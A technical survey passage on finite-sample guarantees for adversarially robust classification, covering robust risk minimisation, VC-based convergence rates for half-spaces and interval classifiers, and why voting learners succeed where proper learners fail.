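# Finite-sample guarantees for empirical adversarial risk minimisation and the role of data geometry in convergence rates

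## Learning from samples when test inputs can be perturbed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. The most successful practical defence so far is adversarial training, which fits a classifier to worst-case altered copies of its training examples. This defence often works less well on new data than on the training set. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, point to robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training set while robust performance on new data gets worse.

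Learning theory studies this gap through finite-sample guarantees, which bound, with a stated probability, how far the robust error of a classifier fitted to n examples can exceed some benchmark. The convergence rate is how fast the bound shrinks as n grows. It depends heavily on geometry, a word with several meanings in this field.

### Robust risk and its empirical version

Suppose examples (X, Y) are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, where X is a vector of d numbers and the label Y is 0 or 1. For each input x, the perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that an attacker may substitute for x. U(x) is usually a ball, the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε in some norm, where ε is the attack radius. For images, the norm is often ℓ∞, which measures the largest change in any coordinate, so the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε.

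The robust risk of a classifier f is the probability that the attacker can succeed:

R(f) = P( f(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ in U(X) ).

When ε = 0, this is the ordinary error rate. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, use an equivalent geometric form. For each label, they take the set of inputs that f gets wrong, enlarge it by ε in every direction (its ε-expansion), and measure the probability that an input with that label falls inside the enlarged set.

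Computing R(f) requires knowing the distribution. The empirical robust risk R̂(f) replaces the probability with the fraction of the n training examples that have at least one allowed perturbation on which f is wrong. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) chooses a classifier f in a fixed class F that minimises R̂(f).

Five points on a line illustrate the definitions. The points at 2 and 9 have label 0, and those at 3, 5 and 6 have label 1. The class F consists of thresholds, which give label 1 to every x at or above some number c. This example uses c = 2.5.

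| Point | True label | Inputs within 0.4 | Outcome at ε = 0.4 | Inputs within 1 | Outcome at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 to 2.4 | correct | 1 to 3 | wrong |
| 3 | 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 | correct | 2 to 4 | wrong |
| 5 | 1 | 4.6 to 5.4 | correct | 4 to 6 | correct |
| 6 | 1 | 5.6 to 6.4 | correct | 5 to 7 | correct |
| 9 | 0 | 8.6 to 9.4 | wrong | 8 to 10 | wrong |

The ordinary error is 0.2, because only the point at 9 has the wrong label. The robust error is also 0.2 at radius 0.4, but rises to 0.6 at radius 1. With a threshold at c, an attacker can cause an error on a point with label 1 when it lies below c + ε, and on a point with label 0 when it lies at or above c − ε. The robust error can therefore be computed by raising the threshold by ε for points with label 1 and lowering it by ε for points with label 0.

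RERM at radius 1 would not pick c = 2.5, because any c above 3 and up to 4 lowers the robust error to 0.4. Such a threshold misclassifies the point at 3 but classifies the point at 2 correctly under every allowed perturbation. It also raises the ordinary error from 0.2 to 0.4, as does every other threshold that minimises the robust error. Dobriban and colleagues stress that the best robust label for an input depends on the labels that the classifier gives nearby, so one cannot find the best robust classifier by choosing the label of each point separately.

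### What adversarial training computes

Exact RERM is infeasible for a neural network. The 0-1 loss, which records only whether a prediction is right or wrong, is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods cannot use it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate adversarial training as choosing network weights to minimise the maximum of a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, over perturbations. They search for this maximum with projected gradient descent, which starts at a point in the ball, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the ball whenever a step leaves it. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) still describes this method, along with a one-step version that needs less computation, as the way practitioners approximate the maximum.

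The search can miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. The loss the search finds is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

The surrogate adds a second discrepancy when there are more than two labels. Suppose that at one perturbed input a network gives the true label probability 0.40 and each of two rivals 0.30, so its prediction is correct and the cross-entropy loss is 0.92. At another perturbed input, it gives the true label 0.45 and one rival 0.55, so its prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. Even a perfect search for the highest loss would return the first input instead of the misclassified one. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes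 with Linear Sample Complexity*, accordingly treats adversarial training as a heuristic for RERM. A theorem about RERM applies to a trained network only as far as that heuristic succeeds.

### Excess risk and its three benchmarks

A robust error of 0.4 may be excellent or poor, depending on what error was achievable. Theorems therefore bound the excess robust risk, which is R(f) minus one of three benchmarks. To compare the benchmarks, we now treat the five points as the whole population, each with probability 0.2, and set the attack radius to 1.

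The best threshold has robust risk 0.4. Classifiers of unrestricted shape can reach 0.2. For example, one that gives label 1 only between 3.5 and 7.5 fails only on the point at 3. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move the points at 2 and 3, which have different labels, to 2.5, where a classifier must give both the same label. The Bayes risk, the lowest possible error without any attack, is 0.

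| Benchmark | Its value | Excess of c = 2.5 | Excess of c = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the class, under attack | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Best of all classifiers, under attack | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary Bayes risk, no attack | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A guarantee that the excess is at most 0.05 allows a robust error of up to 0.45 if the excess is measured against the best threshold, and up to 0.25 if it is measured against the best classifier of any kind. If it is measured against the ordinary Bayes risk, the guarantee would require a robust error of at most 0.05, which no classifier can reach on this population, however large the sample.

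Hanneke and Shaeiri measure excess risk against the best classifier in the class. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure it against the ordinary Bayes risk and split it into two parts: the excess over the best classifier under attack, and the amount by which that classifier's robust risk exceeds the Bayes risk. For c = 2.5, the two parts are 0.4 and 0.2. The second part is due to the attack, so a rate against the Bayes risk can contain a term in ε that no amount of data removes, and comparing it directly with a best-in-class rate would be a mistake.

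### From uniform convergence to a guarantee

The excess over the best of all classifiers is the sum of estimation error and approximation error. Estimation error is the gap between the chosen classifier and the best in its class, and approximation error is the gap between the best in the class and the best of all. For c = 2.5, the full distance from the Bayes risk is 0.6, of which 0.2 is estimation error from a badly placed threshold, 0.2 is approximation error from using only thresholds, and 0.2 is due to the attack. A larger sample can reduce only the estimation error, while a richer class reduces the approximation error but usually makes estimation harder.

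The standard way to bound estimation error is uniform convergence, meaning that empirical and population risk are close for all classifiers in the class at once. Let Δ be the largest value of |R(f) − R̂(f)| over F, let f̂ be the output of RERM, and let f° be the best classifier in F. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + Δ ≤ R̂(f°) + Δ

≤ R(f°) + 2Δ.

The first and last steps use the definition of Δ, and the middle step holds because f̂ minimises R̂. So the estimation error is at most 2Δ. If training stops at a classifier whose empirical robust risk is s above the minimum, the bound becomes 2Δ + s. For a neural network, s is hard to measure because an imperfect search for perturbations underestimates R̂.

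We ask for R̂(f) to be close to R(f) over the whole class because RERM uses the sample to choose its classifier. For a classifier fixed in advance, R̂(f) is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and it converges to R(f) at the rate 1/√n. This argument doesn't apply to the output of RERM, which may have been chosen because its R̂(f) happened to fall below R(f) on this sample.

A finite class shows what this costs. Suppose F has 1,000 members, n is 10,000, and the guarantee may fail with probability δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, applied to each member and combined with a union bound, gives

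Δ ≤ √( ln(2·1000/δ) / (2n) ) ≈ 0.023,

and hence an estimation error of at most 0.046. The attack makes no difference to this calculation, since the robust loss on an example is still either 0 or 1. It needs no assumption about the distribution either. The bound is explicit in n and δ, which *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) describes as the advantage of such guarantees over statements that give only an asymptotic order.

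### Measuring an infinite class

Thresholds form an infinite class, so a union bound over its members gives no useful guarantee. We can instead count the different label patterns the class can produce on a finite sample. The VC dimension V is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have V = 1, because a single point can get either label, but with two points no threshold gives label 1 to the left one and 0 to the right one. Intervals, which give label 1 inside and 0 outside, have V = 2, because they cannot produce the pattern 1, 0, 1 on three points.

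Rademacher complexity measures the same flexibility by a different test. Attach a random sign, +1 or −1, to each sample point, find the function in the class that agrees best with the signs, and average the agreement:

average over signs of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

With labels −1 and +1, threshold classifiers on two points can match three of the four sign patterns perfectly, giving a value of 1 for each. The best value for the remaining pattern, "plus, then minus", is 0. The average is therefore 3/4, compared with 1 for the class of all functions and 0 for a class with a single member. Unlike the VC dimension, this average, called the Rademacher complexity, depends on where the data lie and also applies to real-valued losses. For a class of VC dimension V and a sample of n points, it is at most a constant times √(V/n).

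Without an attack, these measures lead directly to bounds on Δ. Under attack, the relevant patterns describe robust errors, and a class with few label patterns can have many robust-error patterns, so finite VC dimension no longer ensures uniform convergence of the robust risk. Even without an attack, uniform convergence alone does not explain how the models reviewed in *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) can fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict well.

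### Fast rates, slow rates and optimal rates

In ordinary classification, the excess error falls like √(V/n) if even the best classifier in the class makes errors at a constant rate. It can fall like V/n if some classifier in the class makes no errors, which is called the realizable case. For a finite class, the faster rate arises because a classifier with true error above τ gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ e^(−τn). With 1,000 classifiers, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the chance that any such classifier gets every example right drops below δ once τ reaches ln(1000/δ)/n, about 0.001. Halving the excess error takes twice the data at the fast rate and four times the data at the slow one. With V = 10 and a target excess error of 0.01, and ignoring constants, this means about 1,000 examples at the fast rate and 100,000 at the slow rate.

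According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), ordinary empirical risk minimisation achieves the optimal slow rate but can lose a logarithmic factor in the realizable case. Every proper learner, one that must output a member of the hypothesis class, also loses this factor in the worst case. Improper learners, which may for instance output a majority vote of several members, can avoid losing it.

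Proving that a rate is optimal requires both an upper and a lower bound. An upper bound limits the excess risk of one particular learner, but it may be loose, so a slow upper bound is not evidence of a slow learner. A lower bound shows that every learner has at least a certain excess risk on some distribution in a stated set. When the two bounds agree up to constants, they give the minimax rate, which is the smallest worst-case excess risk that any learner can achieve over that set. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) proves an upper bound for ordinary classification that matches a lower bound known since 1996. The set matters as much as the formula, because a rate that is optimal over all distributions may be far too pessimistic for smooth or well-separated ones.

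### Four meanings of geometry

The effect of an attack depends on the shape of the attack set as well as its radius ε. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has corners at Euclidean distance ε√d from its centre, where d is the input dimension. This distance is about 55ε for a 32-by-32 colour image. An attacker can shift a linear score w·x by up to ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest inner product of w with a vector of attack norm at most one. For w = (3, 4), the maximum shift is 5ε under a Euclidean attack and 7ε under an ℓ∞ attack.

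Geometry can also mean the shape of the classifier's decision regions. Enlarging a half-line by ε produces another half-line, but enlarging a complicated region can change its complexity considerably. A related quantity, boundary susceptibility, is the probability that an input lies within ε of a point to which the classifier gives the other label. For the threshold at 2.5, this probability is 0 when ε = 0.4. It rises to 0.4 when ε = 1, because the points at 2 and 3 are then both within ε of the threshold.

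Other results depend on the position and dimension of the data. Two inputs with opposite labels are in conflict when they are at most 2ε apart. This is why, in the example, radius 0.4 does not increase the best classifier's risk, while radius 1 increases it by 0.2. Dimension matters because data with many coordinates may occupy only a small part of the space. Dobriban and colleagues prove that if some coordinates are always zero, an optimal robust classifier can ignore them. Their proof covers any attack norm and does not assume Gaussian data.

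The remaining sense concerns the label probability η(x), the chance that an input at x has label 1. Its smoothness β describes how gradually it changes. For β up to 1, η differs between two inputs by at most a constant times their distance to the power β, and larger values of β put similar limits on derivatives. The margin exponent α describes how rarely η is close to one half. The condition is that η(X) lies within t of one half with probability at most a constant times t^α. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, that probability is 2t for small t, so α = 1. If η jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, no input has a label probability within 0.3 of one half, and the condition holds for every α. But such a jump is not smooth. A continuous η that goes from 0.1 to 0.9 must pass through one half, so inputs can avoid label probabilities near one half only if there are no data where η takes those values.

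## Linear classifiers and intervals: the 0-1 robust risk converges for any distribution

A linear classifier labels a point according to which side of a hyperplane it falls on. For this class, uniform convergence of the robust risk requires independent draws but no assumption about the distribution they come from. Dobriban and colleagues proved this in 2022, in a paper mostly about Gaussian data, and added a theorem for data on a line, where the decision regions may be unions of intervals. Both proofs rely on the fact that enlarging either kind of region by ε does not make its shape more complicated.

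### The worst perturbation of a linear score

We write the labels as −1 and +1. A linear classifier with weights w and threshold c predicts the sign of w·x − c. Its margin on an example (x, y) is y(w·x − c), which is positive when the prediction is correct. A margin of zero counts as an error.

An attacker who adds a vector u to x changes the margin by y(w·u). If u has norm at most ε, then w·u lies between −ε‖w‖* and ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w. The attacker can reach both ends of this range, because the ball is closed, bounded and symmetric. Therefore

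min over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of y(w·(x + u) − c) = y(w·x − c) − ε‖w‖*.

The attack lowers the margin by the same amount at every x. A Euclidean attacker moves x a distance ε straight towards the hyperplane, and past it if ε is large enough. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every coordinate by ε, in the direction determined by the sign of its weight.

With w = (3, 4) and c = 5, the point x = (2, 1) with label +1 has margin 5. At ε = 0.8, the best Euclidean attack moves the point to (1.52, 0.36) and leaves a margin of 1, so the prediction is still correct. The best ℓ∞ attack moves it to (1.2, 0.2), where the margin is −0.6 and the prediction is wrong. The identity gives the same margins, 5 − 0.8·5 = 1 and 5 − 0.8·7 = −0.6.

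If a loss ℓ decreases as the margin grows, its largest value over the ball is its value at the smallest margin. The empirical robust risk is then

(1/n) Σ ℓ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ − c) − ε‖w‖* ).

This formula is exact for linear classifiers, so they don't need the search for perturbations that adversarial training runs on a neural network. With the 0-1 loss, it counts the examples whose margin is at most ε‖w‖*. Since |w·x − c| / ‖w‖* is the distance from x to the hyperplane in the attack norm, a classifier is robustly correct on x exactly when x lies on the correct side and more than ε from the hyperplane.

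### Half-spaces stay half-spaces

The identity also describes the ε-expansion of a decision region. The half-space where w·x ≥ c expands to the half-space where w·x ≥ c − ε‖w‖*. Its boundary keeps its direction and only shifts. An attacker can cause an error on an example with label −1 if it lies in this larger half-space, and on an example with label +1 if w·x ≤ c + ε‖w‖*. The robust risk is therefore

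R(f) = P(Y = −1) · P( w·X ≥ c − ε‖w‖* | Y = −1 ) + P(Y = +1) · P( w·X ≤ c + ε‖w‖* | Y = +1 ).

Both conditional probabilities are probabilities of half-spaces. The class of all half-spaces in d dimensions has VC dimension d + 1, so the standard theory of uniform convergence applies to each term. Combining the two terms with a bound on the observed class shares gives Theorem 8.2 of Dobriban and colleagues. For a constant C and any deviation t > 0,

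P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ t for every linear f ) ≥ 1 − exp( C(d − t²n) ).

The bound becomes useful once t²n is well above d, so the deviation is of order √(d/n). Dobriban and colleagues finish the proof by choosing C sufficiently large, but this is a slip. When t²n exceeds d, a larger C makes the claim stronger, so C would have to be small. The usual form of such a bound avoids the problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier satisfies

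|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

for some other constant C. The rate is the same. Neither form comes with a value for C, so they show how the required sample grows with d but do not give its size.

### Counting robust errors directly

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, had already treated the two classes together, so splitting the risk by class is not necessary. They replace each classifier with a corrupted version that gives a third output, "always wrong", at every x whose perturbation set contains points the classifier labels differently. The corrupted classifier's ordinary risk equals the original's robust risk. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled points on which the hypothesis class can produce every pattern of robust errors.

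For half-spaces under any ℓp attack with p ≥ 1, Cullina and colleagues prove that this dimension is exactly d + 1, the same as without an attack. To see that it cannot be larger, take any d + 2 labelled points. Rescale each classifier so that ‖w‖* = 1, which leaves its predictions unchanged. The classifier then makes a robust error on point i when zᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ − c) is at most ε. The list of all the zᵢ is a linear function of the d + 1 numbers in (w, c), so every possible list lies in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. Some non-zero vector v is orthogonal to that subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least 0. It follows that

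Σ vᵢ(zᵢ − ε) = −ε Σ vᵢ ≤ 0.

Now suppose that some classifier is robustly correct exactly on the points where vᵢ > 0. On those points zᵢ − ε is positive, and on the others it is at most 0. No term of the sum is then negative, and at least one is positive, which contradicts the inequality. So no half-space produces this error pattern. (A constant classifier has w = 0 and cannot be rescaled, but it produces the same pattern as a half-space whose boundary is far from all the points.)

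For the other direction, let the d + 1 points be the origin and the point at distance s along each axis, and let g₀, g₁, …, g_d be any predictions for them, each −1 or +1. The score with c = −g₀ and weights wⱼ = (gⱼ − g₀)/s takes these values at the points. The weights shrink as s grows, so for large enough s, ε‖w‖* is below 1 and the attacker cannot change any of the predictions. The class can therefore produce every error pattern on these points.

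The theorem holds for any closed, convex perturbation set that is symmetric about the origin, not only for norm balls. If the set contains a line or larger subspace, the adversarial VC dimension falls by the dimension of that subspace. For example, an attacker who can change one coordinate without limit reduces it from d + 1 to d, because the attacker can make any linear classifier that uses this coordinate misclassify every input.

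Cullina and colleagues used the adversarial VC dimension V to derive a sufficient sample size for RERM of order (V ln(V/τ) + ln(1/δ))/τ², where τ is the target excess error. They noted that a standard technique gives a sharper bound. A lemma in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the sharper form, (V + ln(1/δ))/τ², for any loss with values 0 and 1. With V = d + 1, this again gives the rate √(d/n).

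No learner can improve on this rate for every distribution. Suppose all the data lie on d + 1 points so far apart that the attack cannot increase the risk of the best half-space. The lowest robust risk in the class then equals the lowest ordinary risk. Any classifier's robust risk is at least its ordinary risk, so any learner's excess robust risk is at least its excess ordinary risk. The known lower bound of order √(d/n) for ordinary classification therefore also applies to excess robust risk.

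The rate depends on the dimension d but not on the radius or norm of the attack, so raw images require many samples. A 32-by-32 colour image has d = 3,072, so with 50,000 images √(d/n) is about 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1.2 million images, ignoring constants. Attack strength affects the benchmark instead. Cullina and colleagues show that a stronger attack can only raise the lowest robust risk in the class.

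### Unions of intervals on a line

Half-spaces are unusual because they keep the same VC dimension when expanded, whereas some classes of finite VC dimension have infinite VC dimension after expansion. For data on a line, however, Dobriban and colleagues could allow more complicated classifiers, whose predicted label changes at most k times from left to right. A threshold has k = 1, and a classifier that predicts +1 only inside one interval has k = 2.

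Each decision region is a union of intervals. Expansion by ε turns an interval (a, b) into (a − ε, b + ε). Neighbouring intervals may then merge, but no interval can split. For example, at ε = 0.5, the intervals (0, 1), (1.6, 3) and (6, 7) become (−0.5, 3.5) and (5.5, 7.5). An expanded region therefore has no more finite endpoints than the original, which has at most k.

The next step needs the distribution function F(x), the probability of a value at or below x, and its empirical version F̂(x), the fraction of the sample at or below x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the gap between them over the whole line at once:

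P( |F̂(x) − F(x)| > s for some x ) ≤ 2 exp(−2ns²).

The inequality holds for every distribution. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this kind in 1956, and Massart found the best constant in 1990. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) gives a shorter proof of a slightly stronger one-sided version, which also removes a restriction on small deviations in Massart's theorem. Applying the one-sided bound in both directions gives the factor 2 in the two-sided inequality.

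An interval from a to b has probability F(b) − F(a), so if F̂ is within s of F everywhere, the empirical probability of the interval is off by at most 2s. In general, the probability of a union of intervals is a sum of values of F at its endpoints with alternating signs. With at most k finite endpoints, the error is at most ks. Setting s = t/k and adding the failure probabilities for the two classes gives the bound in Theorem 8.3:

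P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| > t for some f ) ≤ 4 exp(−2nt²/k²).

Dobriban and colleagues write δ for the deviation t. The deviation is of order k/√n.

With n = 10,000 and t = 0.05, the bound equals 4 exp(−50/k²), which is about 0.000015 for k = 2. For k = 10 it is 2.4, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Reaching 95% confidence at k = 10 would take about 88,000 examples. The bound would then guarantee only that RERM's excess robust risk is at most 0.1, because the excess can be up to twice the uniform deviation.

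### Repairing the interval proof

The proof behind these figures has several loose steps, the first of which is how it counts intervals. Theorem 8.3 covers regions made of at most 2k intervals, but the proof considers classifiers with k boundary points. It assigns each region at most ⌈k/2⌉ intervals, which can be too few. With two boundary points, for example, this allows only one interval, but the region outside the points consists of two half-lines. The proof then assumes that a union of j intervals has j endpoints, when it can have 2j. Counting endpoints directly, as above, avoids these errors when k is the number of label changes. If each region could have 2k intervals, there could be up to 4k − 1 label changes, and the exponent would shrink by a factor of almost 16.

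The second problem is that the proof applies the inequality separately to the examples of each class but uses the full sample size n in the exponent both times. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples have label +1, the distribution function of that class is estimated from only 1,000 points. The last step also treats each class's share of the sample as if it were the true share.

A more careful calculation fixes both. Let p and p̂ be the true and observed shares of label +1. Let A₊ be the set of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error if the label is +1, and A₋ the corresponding set for label −1. Write P₊ and P₋ for the distributions of the inputs in the two classes, and P̂₊ and P̂₋ for their empirical versions. Then R̂(f) − R(f) is the sum of three terms:

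p̂ ( P̂₊(A₊) − P₊(A₊) )

(1 − p̂) ( P̂₋(A₋) − P₋(A₋) )

(p̂ − p) ( P₊(A₊) − P₋(A₋) ).

The class with label +1 has p̂n examples. Its distribution function is therefore off by more than s/√p̂ with probability at most 2 exp(−2ns²). Multiplying by its weight p̂ leaves a contribution of at most ks√p̂ to the error. A rare class has a less accurate distribution function, but it also counts for less. The other class contributes at most ks√(1 − p̂), and the two contributions add up to at most √2·ks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share is within s of the true share except with probability 2 exp(−2ns²), so the last term adds at most s. Altogether,

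P( |R̂(f) − R(f)| > t for some f ) ≤ 6 exp( −2nt² / (√2·k + 1)² ).

The rate k/√n holds for every distribution and every class balance, but the constants are worse. The table compares the two bounds at a deviation of 0.05.

| Label changes k | Failure bound at n = 10,000, original | Examples for 95% confidence, original | Examples for 95% confidence, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000015 | 3,500 | 14,000 |
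| 3 | 0.015 | 7,900 | 26,000 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 22,000 | 62,000 |
| 10 | vacuous | 88,000 | 220,000 |

At k = 2 and n = 10,000, the repaired failure bound is still about 0.2. The repair adds up worst cases, so the true failure probability may be much smaller.

### From k/√n to √(k/n)

The dependence on k is also too pessimistic, because the argument assumes that F̂ has its largest possible error at every endpoint and that these errors all add up. Large errors are unlikely to occur at many endpoints at once, and we can account for this with a VC argument.

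*Answer or Abstain* (2026) proves that unions of at most m intervals have VC dimension 2m. On 2m points, every labelling has at most m runs of ones, so m intervals suffice. On 2m + 1 points, the alternating labelling 1, 0, 1, …, 1 needs m + 1 intervals. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, also list the dimension as proportional to m.

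The same reasoning works for label changes. Any labelling of k + 1 points has at most k changes, while the alternating labelling of k + 2 points has k + 1, so the class has VC dimension k + 1. Expansion does not increase the number of changes. The patterns of robust errors on points with label +1 therefore come from sets with at most k changes, and so do those on points with label −1. The class can produce every error pattern on at most k + 1 points of each label, which limits the adversarial VC dimension to 2k + 2. The general bound now gives

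|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ C √( (k + ln(1/δ)) / n )

for every classifier in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Doubling the number of label changes therefore requires about twice as much data, whereas the k/√n bound would require four times as much. With k = 100 and n = 10,000, √(k/n) is 0.1, while k/√n is 1, which is a vacuous bound on a probability. The older argument is still useful for very small k because its constants are explicit.

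No uniform bound can shrink faster than √(k/n) for every distribution. If we divide the line into k + 1 cells of equal probability, the fraction of the sample in each cell typically differs from the true probability by about 1/√(kn). A classifier with k label changes can select exactly the cells where the sample fraction exceeds the true probability, and the errors in those cells add up to a constant times k · 1/√(kn) = √(k/n).

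### The benchmark and the cost of computing it

These theorems compare RERM with the best classifier in its class, which may itself have high robust risk. If the four corners of a unit square have equal probability and opposite corners share a label, every linear classifier gets at least one corner wrong, so the best robust risk in the class is 0.25 under a small attack. A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest corner has robust risk 0 against Euclidean attacks of radius below one half. Strong attacks can raise the best robust risk in the linear class further. A constant classifier has w = 0, so no attack affects it, and its robust risk is the share of the rarer label. When no hyperplane does better, the theorems guarantee only that RERM's robust risk comes close to this trivial value.

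They also assume that the learner can find the minimiser. The empirical robust 0-1 risk is discontinuous and non-convex, as Dobriban and colleagues point out. For thresholds on the five points of the earlier example, the empirical robust risk at ε = 1 takes the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 as the threshold rises. On a line the minimiser is still easy to find, because the risk changes at no more than n places and a computer can check them all. But in d dimensions the number of ways a hyperplane can split n points grows roughly like n^d, so an exhaustive search soon becomes infeasible as d increases.

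Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, studied this computational problem for learners that must output a half-space, with no assumption on the distribution or the label noise. They gave an efficient algorithm and a nearly matching hardness result. Their results imply that ℓ∞ attacks are computationally harder to handle than ℓp attacks with finite p ≥ 2. The attack norm therefore affects the computing time, although it has no effect on the √(d/n) rate.

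Stronger assumptions can make the problem easier. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) covers random classification noise, in which chance alone decides which labels are flipped. The dual-norm identity reduces robust learning to finding a half-space with a large margin, and minimising a suitable convex surrogate does this efficiently for every ℓp attack with p ≥ 1. If the loss is convex and decreasing, the empirical robust risk is also convex, and Dobriban and colleagues give a formula for the minimiser when the loss is linear and the attacks are ℓ∞.

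*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) allows arbitrary label noise but requires the input density to be log-concave (as Gaussians are), with light tails and the same variance in every direction. Its algorithm returns a classifier whose ordinary error is within a constant times τ of the best half-space's and whose boundary susceptibility is at most a constant times ε. This guarantee differs from a small excess robust risk. The number of examples the algorithm needs is d to a power of order 1/τ², up to logarithmic factors. For τ = 0.1, that is d to a power of around 100, whereas RERM with unlimited computing time needs a number of examples proportional to 100d.

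## Why robust risk minimisation can fail for general classes, and how voting repairs it

RERM works for half-spaces and for unions of intervals because expansion keeps their decision regions simple, but it can fail for other classes. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner, including RERM, can learn robustly, however large the sample. The attack sets in their example are ordinary balls, and the class always contains a classifier with robust risk 0. They also found an improper learner that succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, but their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with that dimension. Two papers from 2026 removed this exponential growth by taking a majority vote of classifiers that RERM fits to random parts of the sample.

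### Few label patterns, many error patterns

In this example, the points 0 and 10 on a line both have label +1, and the attack has radius 1. The class consists of four classifiers, each of which gives label +1 everywhere except at the isolated inputs in the table.

| Classifier | Inputs with label −1 | Robust error at 0 | Robust error at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | no | no |
| B | 0.5 | yes | no |
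| C | 10.5 | no | yes |
| D | 0.6 and 10.6 | yes | yes |

The four classifiers produce all four patterns of robust error on the two points, yet the class has VC dimension 1. To label two inputs in every possible way, the class would need two classifiers that give −1 to the first input, one that also gives −1 to the second and one that doesn't. But each input gets −1 from at most one classifier.

The construction extends to any number m of points whose balls do not overlap. The class then has 2^m classifiers, one for each error pattern. Each classifier can have its own exceptional inputs because a ball contains infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension stays at 1, while the adversarial VC dimension is at least m, so no sample size ensures uniform convergence of the robust risk for every class of VC dimension 1.

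### Why no proper learner succeeds

A second small example shows why no rule for choosing a member of the class works, even one that does not rely on uniform convergence. Take the points 0, 10 and 20, all with label +1, and three classifiers that output −1 only at 0.5, only at 10.5 and only at 20.5, respectively. The data come from two of the three points, with equal probability, and the learner does not know which two. The classifier that outputs −1 near the unused point has robust risk 0.

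Suppose the learner sees one example, at 0. It can rule out the first classifier but has to guess between the other two. A wrong guess has robust risk 1/2, so the average robust risk is 1/4.

For a sample of size n, Montasser and colleagues use 3n points and keep only the classifiers with exceptional inputs near exactly n of them. The data are uniform on 2n of the points, and the sample contains at most n of those. A careful learner picks a classifier that is robustly correct on the whole sample, so its n robust errors fall on unseen points. Each of these points is among the 2n with probability at least one half. The classifier therefore makes robust errors on at least n/2 of the 2n points on average, so its average robust risk is again at least 1/4. It follows that for every proper learner there is some distribution on which the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

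A larger sample would solve this particular problem. To make every sample size insufficient, Montasser and colleagues build one such construction for each sample size n and place each in a different part of the space. They also make each classifier output −1 at the data points of all the other constructions, which stops a learner from using a classifier built for another n instead. The combined class still has VC dimension 1.

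The example depends on decision regions that contain isolated points. The 2019 paper left open whether the classes of functions that real neural networks compute have a similar gap between proper and improper learning.

In the three-point example, an improper learner can succeed without any data by outputting the majority vote of the three classifiers, which is not in the class. Only one classifier is wrong at each exceptional input, so the vote gives +1 everywhere and has robust risk 0.

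### The boosting learner and the dual VC dimension

The improper learner of 2019 also outputs a majority vote, but it uses an elaborate procedure to choose the voters. Its sample-size bound depends on the dual VC dimension V*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. V* is the largest number of classifiers for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. It is always below 2^(V+1), and some classes reach 2^(V+1) − 1. For half-spaces, V* is of the same order as V.

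The learner first runs RERM on every subsample of a size proportional to V. It then lists all allowed perturbations of the training examples, merging two whenever each fitted classifier gives them the same label, which makes the list finite. Finally, it builds the vote by boosting. In each round, it finds a fitted classifier whose weighted error on the list is below 1/3, then shifts weight towards the inputs that this classifier gets wrong.

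Such a classifier exists for any weights. Ordinary learning can reach an error below 1/3 with a number of draws proportional to V from the weighted list, and RERM on the training examples behind those draws labels every draw correctly. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct at every input on the list, so the majority vote makes no robust error on the training set.

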